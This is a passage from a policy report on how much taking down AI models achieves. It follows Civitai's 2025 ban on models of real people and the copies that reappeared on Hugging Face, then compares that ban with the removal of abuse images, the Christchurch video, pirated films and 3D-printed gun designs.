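| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model with earlier closed models, and found that the gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's work, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking but still half a year behind closed models. The most recent figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which on 3 December put Moonshot's Kimi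 K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

The gap may soon widen. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind because of chip restrictions and because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. It also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a wide gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a long delay when closed models are improving as quickly as they did in 2026.

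If a government withdrew a new closed model on the day of its release, and nobody restricted open ones, the public could probably download a similar model within three to seven months. Withdrawing it half a year after release might achieve very little. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario was that an open model equivalent to Mythos would appear within 18 months. Three months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with Mythos Preview's abilities "have now arrived".

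AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic used it that way. Members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 came out. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they have the repaired software, and Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay. The makers of the Firefox browser had published security fixes but not yet sent them to users, and the model used those fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

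Mishcon de Reya concludes that keeping weights closed may delay the long-term outcome but will not change it. The length of the delay depends on whom the withdrawal is meant to stop. It is three to seven months for people who can rent or buy a rack of GPUs, or find a provider to run the model for them. For people limited to a single home graphics card, it is longer, though not by much. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card match the best closed ones within a year or less.

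## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people: what was removed and what came back

GLM-5.3 is so large that most people need a company's help to get or run it. Image generators are far smaller and run on home computers, so taking one down mainly makes its files harder to find. In the best-measured takedown of this kind, Civitai, an American website for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Researchers had counted the site's models a few months earlier, and a reporter later found thousands of the deleted ones on Hugging Face.

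### Add-on models, and how many there were

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 94% of the files on Civitai were add-ons, which work only with a full image generator such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Anyone can download those generators too.

People usually make add-ons by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a model further that takes little computation. If one layer of the generator holds a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA leaves those million numbers unchanged and trains two thin tables, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, whose product it adds to the original. The thin tables hold only 16,000 numbers, so the file that people share is tiny compared with the generator. An add-on trained on photographs of one person will reproduce that person's face and body in any scene the user describes. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in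 *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that many makers used as few as 20 photographs, and that one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a home computer.

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Makers added nearly 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone. Wagner and Cetinic used a different label in the site's data, "person of interest", and counted a similar number, 33,804. They could identify 8,243 different people among the subjects.

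Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed the Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% of those depicting a real person depicted a woman. Some of these people were hardly celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

At the time, Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people on its pages but allowed models that could make them, as long as the models' sample pictures weren't sexual. Anyone who downloaded a model could then use it to make any picture they wanted on their own computer. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests that users posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for images of real people or tools to make them, and some were explicit despite the rules.

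The 15 million downloads don't measure how many abusive images people made, because some people wanted ordinary portraits or satire and others may have made thousands of sexual images from a single download.

### How payment companies forced the ban

Civitai acted under pressure from the companies that process card payments, not on the orders of a court or regulator. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site first banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card service and would stop taking card payments on 23 May. Users could then no longer buy Buzz, the currency they spend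 on generating images on the site.

Civitai had announced the ban on models of real people the day before. In its *Policy Update* (2025), the company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. It also mentioned the EU's AI Act and the American Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed days earlier. Neither law is likely to have compelled the ban. Two months later, the AI newsletter Transformer noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

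Civitai removed every model and picture based on a real person, including innocuous ones. The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. A rule this broad is easier to apply, since nobody has to judge what each model is for, and Civitai had already labelled many of the affected models. It said it hoped to bring some models back once it could verify that the people depicted had agreed.

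404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another site, Tensor.Art, soon announced a "temporary" restriction on pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason. Card companies evidently have strong influence over sites that sell things, but much less over volunteers who give copies away.

### What moved to Hugging Face

Some Civitai users expected the ban and began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May. They sped up when the company announced the new policy, copying models from Civitai to Hugging Face, in some cases with a program that copied files in batches. This was practical because the files are small. If the average add-on takes up 100 megabytes, all 50,000 would fill 5 terabytes, less than the weights of Kimi K3 alone.

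In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to copies on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress's name would not find them. But the volunteers had built an index that listed each model under its old name with a link to the copy. Wagner and Cetinic gave the reporter a spreadsheet of everything Civitai had deleted, and the reporter looked up the entries in the index.

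The reporter found 5,000 of the 50,000 models on Hugging Face, which suggests that at least a tenth came back. The count included only models that the volunteers had already indexed with a link to Hugging Face, and the volunteers were still uploading when the article came out. It left out copies on other hubs, in private chat groups, and on the disks of people who had downloaded the models earlier. Nobody knows how much larger the true share is, but it could be most of the 50,000.

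Before the ban, Hugging Face held few models of this kind. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 there among the Stable Diffusion and Flux models they examined, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. They left out rarely used models, so the 197 isn't strictly comparable with the 5,000, but Civitai's ban seems to have greatly increased the number on Hugging Face.

If Civitai had shared its hashes of the deleted models, Hugging Face could have checked uploads against them and blocked most of these copies on the day they arrived. The spreadsheet included the hash of every deleted model, and the index let people look models up by hash, so the volunteers had presumably changed the names but not the files. Uploaders could have evaded the check by altering each file slightly, but that would have meant extra work and rebuilding the index.

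### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokesperson told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found. Transformer sent the company a list of links to models. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of them and had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material.

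Transformer also found a model on Hugging Face that someone had made explicitly for sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. It had been there for almost five months, so the uploader must have posted it before Civitai's ban. The ban was therefore not the only cause of Hugging Face's difficulty.

Observers disagreed about whether Hugging Face's rules covered the models. 404 Media found that the rules banned sexual content created without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people, which can also produce harmless pictures. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well want those for satire. Hawkins and colleagues had read the policy more strictly. They thought nearly all such models broke a clause against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented.

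### What hubs remove, and on whose judgement

Hugging Face had faced this sort of problem since at least 2022. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) treat model hubs as intermediaries, like social networks that host other people's posts, but with a harder job. A model can contain content, because it may reproduce things from its training data, and it is also a tool that people can use for very different purposes. A moderator can see what is wrong with an offensive photograph, but the harm a model does depends largely on what people later ask it for.

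GPT-4chan is an early example of a model that a hosting site blocked. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who makes YouTube videos, trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. He let it post there more than 30,000 times, then put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face had no content policy covering such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors use it with one click. Staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers who study hate speech might have had a use for it.

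Delangue's first idea would have kept the model available to people with the skill to run it themselves, but not to casual visitors. Hugging Face now offers a similar option, which lets uploaders require users to accept conditions before downloading a model.

The disadvantage of leaving these decisions to a company became clear in late 2023. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face had taken down several models that produced recordings of the Chinese president singing, but kept hosting models that did essentially the same with President Joe Biden. A Hugging Face co-founder, who removed one of the Xi models, said that making models for "political purposes" broke the licence of the underlying software, and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models.

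China had blocked Hugging Face not long before, so some readers suspected that the company was trying to please Beijing. 404 Media raised the question but had no proof. A simpler explanation is that staff acted on the models that came to their attention. Either way, the company removed a model from someone who made fun of Xi but not from someone who made fun of Biden, and neither had a published standard to appeal to. It also applied its impersonation rule inconsistently afterwards, leaving up thousands of models in 2025 of women who had not agreed to them either.

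Gorwa and Veale want hubs to become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point", meaning a place where rules about AI can take effect. That requires rules written by someone other than the hub. Civitai's ban had clearer terms than Hugging Face's decisions, but those terms largely reflected what payment companies would accept, and those companies do not answer to the public for what they refuse to serve.

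### Copies across eight hubs

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied how unwanted image models spread between sites in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules and found 42,906 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each model's description, picked out the text-to-image models, and sorted them by the harmful uses their makers advertised. This left 23,947 models as of May 2026. Two people checked random samples of 500 at each step and agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time on the first step and 90% on the second.

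Wang and colleagues defined "harmful" broadly, to include anything that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. The largest groups were sexualised poses and copies of other people's characters. Only 935 of the models depicted real people, far fewer than the 50,000 Civitai deleted. But a keyword search would miss a file called "Test model", so the low number doesn't show that models of real people had disappeared.

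Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate listing, so the same model can appear several times in their total.

| What the figure describes | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored from another hub, all eight hubs | 9,760 of 23,947 | 40.76% |
| Mirrored from another hub, leaving out one archive | 1,442 of 15,629 | 9.2% |
| Banned at the source but still available through the archive | 997 of 8,318 | 11.99% |
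| The same 997 as a share of everything collected | 997 of 23,947 | 4.2% |

Wang and colleagues report the first and third figures, and the other two follow from their numbers. One archive supplies 8,318 of the 9,760 mirrored listings. It exists to collect models from elsewhere, so all its entries count as mirrors. On the other seven hubs, uploaders marked fewer than a tenth of the listings as coming from another site. Some uploaders presumably copy models without saying so, which would make the real share higher.

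The 11.99% means that about one in eight of the archive's 997 harmful listings, all of which came from Civitai, were no longer on Civitai. The models behind the rest had not been banned there. The figure is not the share of banned models that survived, which somebody could find only by starting from a list of everything the hubs had removed and looking for each item, as 404 Media did with the spreadsheet.

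People reacted quickly when Civitai tightened its policy on sexual content on 23 April 2025. The eight hubs gained more new harmful listings that April than in any other month of the study. The archive held 62% of them, and 79% of the archive's share arrived on 24 April, the day after the change. Wang and colleagues interpret this as makers moving to a more tolerant site, but since so much arrived on one day, it may equally have been a bulk import by the people who run the archive. New uploads of harmful models to Civitai hardly changed, at 451 in April and 446 in May.

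The copies were surprisingly concentrated. The archive mostly links to files on other companies' servers, chiefly Hugging Face's. Wang and colleagues followed the links for 2,099 of the models and found 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the pages holding them had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who have little reason to report a page that doesn't say what it holds.

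A company of Hugging Face's size could manage to close 424 accounts, and Transformer had pointed to a handful of the most active uploaders a year earlier. The users could open new accounts or move to a less cooperative host, but they would have to upload everything again, and many links in the index would stop working.

Even if hubs removed the files, companies would still run the models for customers. Wang and colleagues found that two inference providers offered 3,930 of the harmful listings, with nearly all of these coming from one provider. That provider could refuse to run them at any time.

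### Image editors that need only one photograph

By 2026 people no longer needed an add-on of a person to make a sexual image of them, because general image editors could alter a photograph from a written instruction. Hugging Face hosts many of these editors as "Spaces", free demonstrations that run in a web browser. In June 2026 AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology platforms, tested the models behind the most prominent Spaces.

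In the test described in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the researchers gave each editor a picture of a clothed woman, generated with AI to avoid harming anyone, and one short instruction to undress her. Seven of the top nine models complied, though the researchers made no attempt to get around safeguards. The test used one prompt on one kind of picture, so it shows that the ability was easy to access but not how well it works on real photographs.

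The researchers then put their own image editors on Hugging Face for a week, under names that didn't suggest sexual content, and recorded what people asked for. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those asked to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded image. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, that person was a child. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of its classifications by hand.

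Only 3.6% of the requests involved anyone recognisable. The rest showed apparently ordinary people, though the researchers could not tell how many of them were real. Civitai's ban on add-ons of named people mainly protects those well known enough for a stranger to make an add-on of them, and does not help a schoolgirl whose classmate has a photograph of her.

Hugging Face has more control over these editors than over the add-ons, because it runs the Spaces on its own infrastructure and can switch one off for everybody at once, although the model behind it may still be available to download. Its response was limited. Senator Margaret Hassan noted in a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published that Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors used, and had said it could not technically filter prompts or scan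 outputs across the whole platform.

That may be true of a universal filter, since outsiders write the code for each Space. But a hub can also test a tool from the outside before or after it goes live. AI Forensics said in a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it had built a prototype that does this automatically and had identified Spaces able to produce such images. Hugging Face would have to run such tests repeatedly on a site with 1.5 million Spaces, which would cost money but wouldn't require anyone else's cooperation. It may also have a legal reason to run them, because in June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on nudification apps, planned to start on 2 December.

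### Whether abuse fell

No study has measured whether fewer people became victims after Civitai's ban. The surveys of Civitai's models and paid requests all use data from before the ban. Wang and colleagues collected their data afterwards, but they counted models, which doesn't show how many images people made with them. Most of the abuse takes place on private computers, where nobody can count it.

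The ban probably reduced the making of such images to some extent. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it would significantly hamper their production, "at least temporarily". People had used Civitai to browse and compare these models and to pay others to make more. Volunteers saved old models but did not replace all of those functions. The ban may have had its largest effect on models that had not yet been made, since makers had been adding thousands a month and lost their main audience, but nobody has counted how many they went on to make in private.

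Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue more generally in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that friction reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it. They describe developers and hubs as bottlenecks because a small number of them supply these tools to very many users. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a hosted image generator with filters. They say nobody is known to have used it successfully for such abuse on a large scale, while people widely misused open models released in the same year. This is good evidence that how a model is first released matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of a takedown three years later, when users already had the files and could replace a missing add-on in 15 minutes.

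Any drop in abuse at Civitai may have been accompanied by an increase elsewhere. Some former users probably gave up, some went to the archive, and others may have switched to the image editors, which were improving over the same period. So even if somebody had measured a rise or fall in abuse after May 2025, it would be difficult to attribute to the ban.

Hugging Face displays monthly downloads for the models it hosts, and the researchers' spreadsheet identifies which of them came from Civitai. It would be fairly easy to add up the downloads of these copies and compare the total with the figures that Hawkins and colleagues collected before the ban. This would give a first estimate of how many users followed the models to Hugging Face, though not of the number of pictures or victims.

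## How other harmful files are removed: abuse images, the Christchurch video, pirated films and gun designs

Nobody measured whether abuse fell after Civitai's ban, but there is better evidence about efforts to remove other harmful files. That evidence also helps test Mark MacCarthy's comparison between a ban on AI models and the laws against child abuse images, pirated works and guns. Companies, charities and governments have had partial success in removing abuse images, pirated films and the video of the Christchurch terrorist attack from the internet. The US government mostly acted too late against designs for a 3D-printed gun.

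### Child sexual abuse images

The same abuse images circulate for years. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, online companies sent it 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were distinct, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were distinct. More than half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos were therefore repeats. Companies can catch these repeats with hash matching, which recognises files that somebody has already identified.

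It works in five steps.

1. An analyst looks at a suspect picture and decides whether it shows child sexual abuse. At NCMEC, analysts review each picture at least three times before adding it to the shared list.
2. Software computes a hash, a short code of fixed length, from the picture.
3. NCMEC or a similar body sends the codes to online companies. It does not have to send the pictures, so fewer people see them.
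4. When a user uploads a file, the company's software computes its code and looks for a match on the list.
5. If there is a match, the company can block the upload, or remove the file if it is already online, and report it.

How well hash matching detects altered pictures depends on the type of hash. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so a copy saved at lower quality no longer matches. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine grey squares and records, for each pair of neighbours in a row, whether the left square is brighter than the right. That gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Resizing or slightly darkening the picture changes few of them, so the software can treat two pictures as the same if, say, no more than five answers differ. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also flags more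 innocent pictures. PhotoDNA, a well-known tool for finding abuse images, uses a more elaborate perceptual hash.

The lists are long, but few companies use them. NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, had 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 added during the year. Only 54 of its members subscribed to the list, according to its *All-time hash data*. The two lists probably overlap, so their sum would overstate the total. A few dozen companies could still cover a large share of the world's uploads if they include the biggest platforms.

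Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, companies must report abuse images but don't have to monitor their users or search for such material. Once a company has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, it must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. The largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones. Before Congress raised them in 2024, the maximum fines were $150,000 and $300,000 (U.S. Code, 2022).

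A company that never looks for abuse images will therefore have little to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 sent it any reports in 2025, and five of those sent more than 75% of the reports. Some of the companies that sent none may have had nothing to find. Britain's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act go further and now require services to use hash matching, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

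NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It sent companies more than 172,000 notices about particular images or videos, and the material took an average of 2.6 days to come down. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs a program that crawls public web pages for known abuse images. When it finds one, it automatically sends the host a removal notice, then checks the page every 24 hours and sends further notices until the image is gone.

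The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021) covers the 5.4 million images that the centre verified on the services of more than 760 companies between 2018 and 2020. Half of the removals took less than a day, but one in ten took more than 42 days. Pictures of older teenagers stayed up much longer than pictures of young children, presumably because it was harder for hosts to tell that the person was under 18.

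Many of the images also came back. In 48% of cases, the centre had already flagged the same image or video to the same company. For some companies the rate was above 80%, according to the centre's press release, *New data-driven report shows depth of internet companies’ failure to curb spread*. If a company deletes a file but does not check new uploads against it, anyone with a copy can post it again. The centre wrote the report partly to persuade governments to regulate these companies. Its crawler doesn't generally reach the big social networks, so the figures mostly describe smaller hosts that may take less care. One of those hosts, a file-storage service run by the French telecommunications company Free, accounted for almost half of everything the crawler detected.

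Many child abuse images remain online despite efforts to remove them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* counts 311,610 confirmed reports of pages or files that contained abuse images or led to them. The charity also found 15,031 commercial sites selling such material, 114% more than in 2024, according to The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026). Analysts may have become better at finding the sites, and nobody knows how many there would be if companies stopped removing them, so these numbers do not show that removal fails.

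Hash matching also cannot recognise a picture that nobody has yet examined, and AI image generators make new pictures on demand. NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023. Its staff can add each of these to the hash list, but the next picture from the same generator will have a different hash.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down. Nobody reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

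Facebook then made a hash of the video so that its software could find and remove similar ones. According to the company's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies worldwide in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, about four-fifths, during upload, before anyone on its services could see them. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* gives the remainder as approximately 300,000.

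These figures come from Facebook and cover only the copies it caught. Sonderby, one of the company's senior lawyers, did not say how many people watched the 300,000 copies that got through. The 4,000 views appear to be of the original only.

Altered versions were harder to catch. Some people had recorded the video as it played on a screen, which can add borders and change the colours and proportions enough that image matching fails. Facebook began matching the sound as well. Fewer than 200 people had watched the video live, but within days Facebook had shared more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group that keeps a common database of hashes.

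Facebook responded quickly because its software could check every upload and the company could decide to remove the video without a court order or long debate. It had no such control over the file-sharing site. Still, blocking most copies on the first day probably did a lot of good, since interest in the video was highest then and each blocked upload spared some people from seeing it.

### Pirated films

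The evidence on piracy is more useful for judging friction, because economists have measured what people did after losing access. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice closed Megaupload, a site where users stored files and shared links to them. It held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes), much of it pirated film, and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. The government seized its servers, and within days nobody could download anything from it.

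Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, studied what happened to legal sales. They could not simply compare sales before and after the closure, because film sales rise and fall for many reasons, such as Christmas. They instead used the fact that Megaupload was much more popular in some countries than in others. Nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited it or its sister site in December 2011, compared with under 2% in the United States. Their model for each country was:

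change in purchases = *p* × *n* × *V* + trend

Here *V* is the number of visits to Megaupload before it closed, *n* is the number of films illegally downloaded per visit, and *p* is the probability that someone who could no longer download a film would pay for it instead. The trend is the change that would have happened without the closure. If *p* is above zero, sales should rise most where Megaupload had been most popular.

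Danaher and Smith estimated that in the 18 weeks after the US Justice Department shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload, the digital revenue of the film studios they studied was 6.5% to 8.5% higher than it would have been if the site had stayed open. The estimate covers only 12 countries and probably depends heavily on the few where the site was very popular. The department replaced the site with a warning about piracy, which may have frightened some people into paying.

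Governments more often block sites than close them. Internet providers stop connecting customers to a blocked site, but the site and its files stay online. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. Providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site, in 2012. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. Danaher and colleagues used a market research company's records of volunteers' web use to check whether people who had relied most on the blocked sites changed their habits more than people who had rarely used them.

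All three rounds of blocking sharply reduced visits to the sites they covered. In 2012, visits to The Pirate Bay fell by 80% to 95%, depending on how heavily people had used it, but legal viewing did not rise. The heaviest users' visits fell from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to similar sites rose from 80 to 103. Their use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around a block, nearly tripled from a low level.

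The results were different when providers blocked many sites at once. After the 2014 round, affected users watched 7% to 12% more on paid streaming services, and new subscriptions rose. They also made fewer visits to the pirate sites that remained open. The 2013 round had similar effects.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Most people who used The Pirate Bay probably knew another site. When dozens of sites disappeared together, people had to find an unfamiliar one, learn how to use it and risk downloading malicious software, so a paid service looked better. Blocking many sites may also have made the law seem more serious. The researchers compared their results with earlier studies, several of which had found that enforcement had no effect.

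| What happened | Did the files themselves go? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| US government closed Megaupload, 2012 | Yes | Digital film revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5% |
| Publishers had pirated e-books removed from websites and search results | Yes | Sales of the affected titles rose by 15% |
| Authorities closed Kino.to, a German site of links to pirated films | No | Legal viewing did not rise, and new link sites appeared |
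| Dutch providers blocked The Pirate Bay | No | Piracy did not fall for long |
| British providers blocked The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No | Legal viewing did not rise |
| British providers blocked 53 sites, 2014 | No | Paid streaming rose by 7% to 12% |

Deleting the files breaks every link to them, and somebody has to find and upload them all again, whereas a deleted list of links is easy to replace. Another study of Megaupload found that after the site was shut down, cinema takings rose for the biggest films but fell for smaller ones.

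The film industry has an interest in these findings. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed in an earlier draft of the site-blocking study that their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and said that nobody outside had any control over the work. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says that once he receives studio data, he is guaranteed the right to publish the results even if the studios dislike them. These assurances are easier to believe given the finding that the 2012 block did not increase legal viewing, which the industry is unlikely to have wanted.

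Piracy continued despite all of these measures. After the 2014 round, visits to the blocked sites were still at about an eighth of their earlier level, partly through VPNs. But this was a large drop, given that the British courts had not removed any films from the internet.

### 3D-printed gun designs

Defense Distributed, an American non-profit organisation founded by Cody Wilson, publishes computer files for making guns and gun parts. In early May 2013 it posted the design for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that almost anyone with a 3D printer could produce. On 8 May the State Department wrote to the group demanding that it remove the Liberator files and those for nine other components. The department argued that the files were technical data about weapons, and that posting them where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting them without permission.

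Wilson complied within a day or so, but people had already downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet* quotes Wilson as saying that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard." He promised only to take it off his own servers. The headline of the Christian Science Monitor's *Online blueprint for 3D gun violates export law US says* (2013) that week included the words "Too late now". Three years later, every file that Defense Distributed had taken down was still available on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

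The State Department's powers covered only exports. Americans could legally make such a gun for themselves, and Defense Distributed could have given the files to Americans alone. But it could not identify which visitors to a public website were American, so the rule about foreigners removed the files for everyone. The 2026 order against Anthropic had the same effect on its models.

Defense Distributed later sued, claiming among other things that the government was violating its freedom of speech. It asked for permission to publish while the case continued, arguing that refusal was absurd because the files were already on The Pirate Bay. A federal appeals court rejected the request by two votes to one. Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, wrote for the majority that the group also wanted to publish new files, including instructions for a computer-controlled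 milling machine to make the metal lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The lower receiver is the only part of the rifle that US law treats as a firearm, and one made at home need not carry a serial number.

Davis compared the consequences of a mistake in each direction. If the court wrongly stopped Defense Distributed from publishing, the group would lose its rights until the end of the case. If the court wrongly let it publish, the new files "would never go away", even if the government eventually won. Davis concluded that most of the potential harm had not yet happened.

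Judge Jones, who dissented, thought the danger was much smaller because many of the files were already widely available and the world was "awash with small arms". The majority replied that the world was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no technical skill. Jones also noted that the State Department had taken two years to rule on most of the files, and that Defense Distributed had been unable to publish them for more than three years. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

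Davis was right that the two kinds of mistake differ, because nobody can recall a published file. But the same reasoning would favour the government in nearly every dispute over online publication, since almost anything posted online may stay there. It also understates how serious a delay of several years is. The argument is much stronger when officials must decide quickly and give reasons.

### What makes an AI model easier to remove

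Gun designs resemble AI models more closely than the other files do. Both have lawful uses, and both do harm only when somebody with a suitable machine uses them. Viewing an abuse image harms the child in it again, and watching the Christchurch video does harm at once, but an unused model on a disk harms nobody. So a government can still prevent some harm after people have downloaded a model, for example by stopping companies from running it for customers.

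This matters most for models as large as GLM-5.3, which most people can run only with a company's help. People can use the other files without such help, since anyone with a phone can view an abuse image and shops sell 3D printers to the public.

Large models are also expensive to put back online after a takedown. Megaupload's closure had a lasting effect partly because nobody could easily upload its 25 petabytes again. Few volunteers could afford to distribute a model the size of GLM-5.3, but small models and add-ons are cheap to share.

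The hubs also have far fewer files to check. NCMEC dealt with 61.8 million images, videos and other files in 2025, while Hugging Face hosts about 3 million models in total. Comparing the hash of each new upload with a list of banned models would take very little computing.

The piracy research suggests how hubs might use such a list. Civitai's ban on models of real people resembles the British block on The Pirate Bay in 2012, because each cut off one popular source whose users already knew where else to go. If Civitai, Hugging Face and the other large hubs had removed the same models together, users would have had to find an unfamiliar site, and some would probably have given up. Like Kino.to, the volunteers' index of deleted Civitai models linked to files hosted elsewhere, in this case on Hugging Face. Closing the index would have achieved little, but removing the files would have broken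 its links, as the closure of Megaupload did to the sites that depended on it.

That comparison has limits. British courts could give orders to a few internet providers that served 98% of the market, but no court has power over every model hub. The British studies also measured how many people switched to a legal service offering much the same films. Someone who wants a model for ordinary work can switch to a hosted one, but someone who wants sexual images of a classmate has no legal alternative. Such people may give up or search harder, and the piracy studies do not show which is more likely.

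### What makes it harder

A single copy of a model can do much more harm than a single copy of a picture, because it can produce any number of pictures or messages, and its owner can run it as a service for thousands of people. Facebook stopped about four-fifths of the copies of the Christchurch video at upload, which presumably reduced the number of people who saw it. Removing four-fifths of the copies of a model might reduce its use far less. The proportion of copies removed is therefore a poor measure of success for models. Counting the people who can still use the model would be better, but much harder.

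Taking down a model also doesn't remove its output. If a hub deletes an image generator that people have used to make abuse images, those images stay wherever people put them, and companies must find each one separately.

The greatest difficulty is that AI models also have lawful uses. The Internet Watch Foundation says that material meeting Interpol's baseline standard for abuse images is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries, so the people who compile the lists have to decide only what a picture shows. Anyone compiling a list of banned models would have to run each one and then decide whether its harmful uses outweigh its lawful ones. Reasonable people will disagree about a security model such as GLM-5.3, as they did about the gun files. A shared list would also spread one organisation's mistakes to every hub that used it.

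People disagree much less about models made for a single abusive purpose. Almost nobody will defend an add-on trained to produce sexual images of a particular child, so a list confined to models like that would most resemble the existing lists. Hubs could start there, though the list would have no effect on general image editors that can make such images from one photograph.

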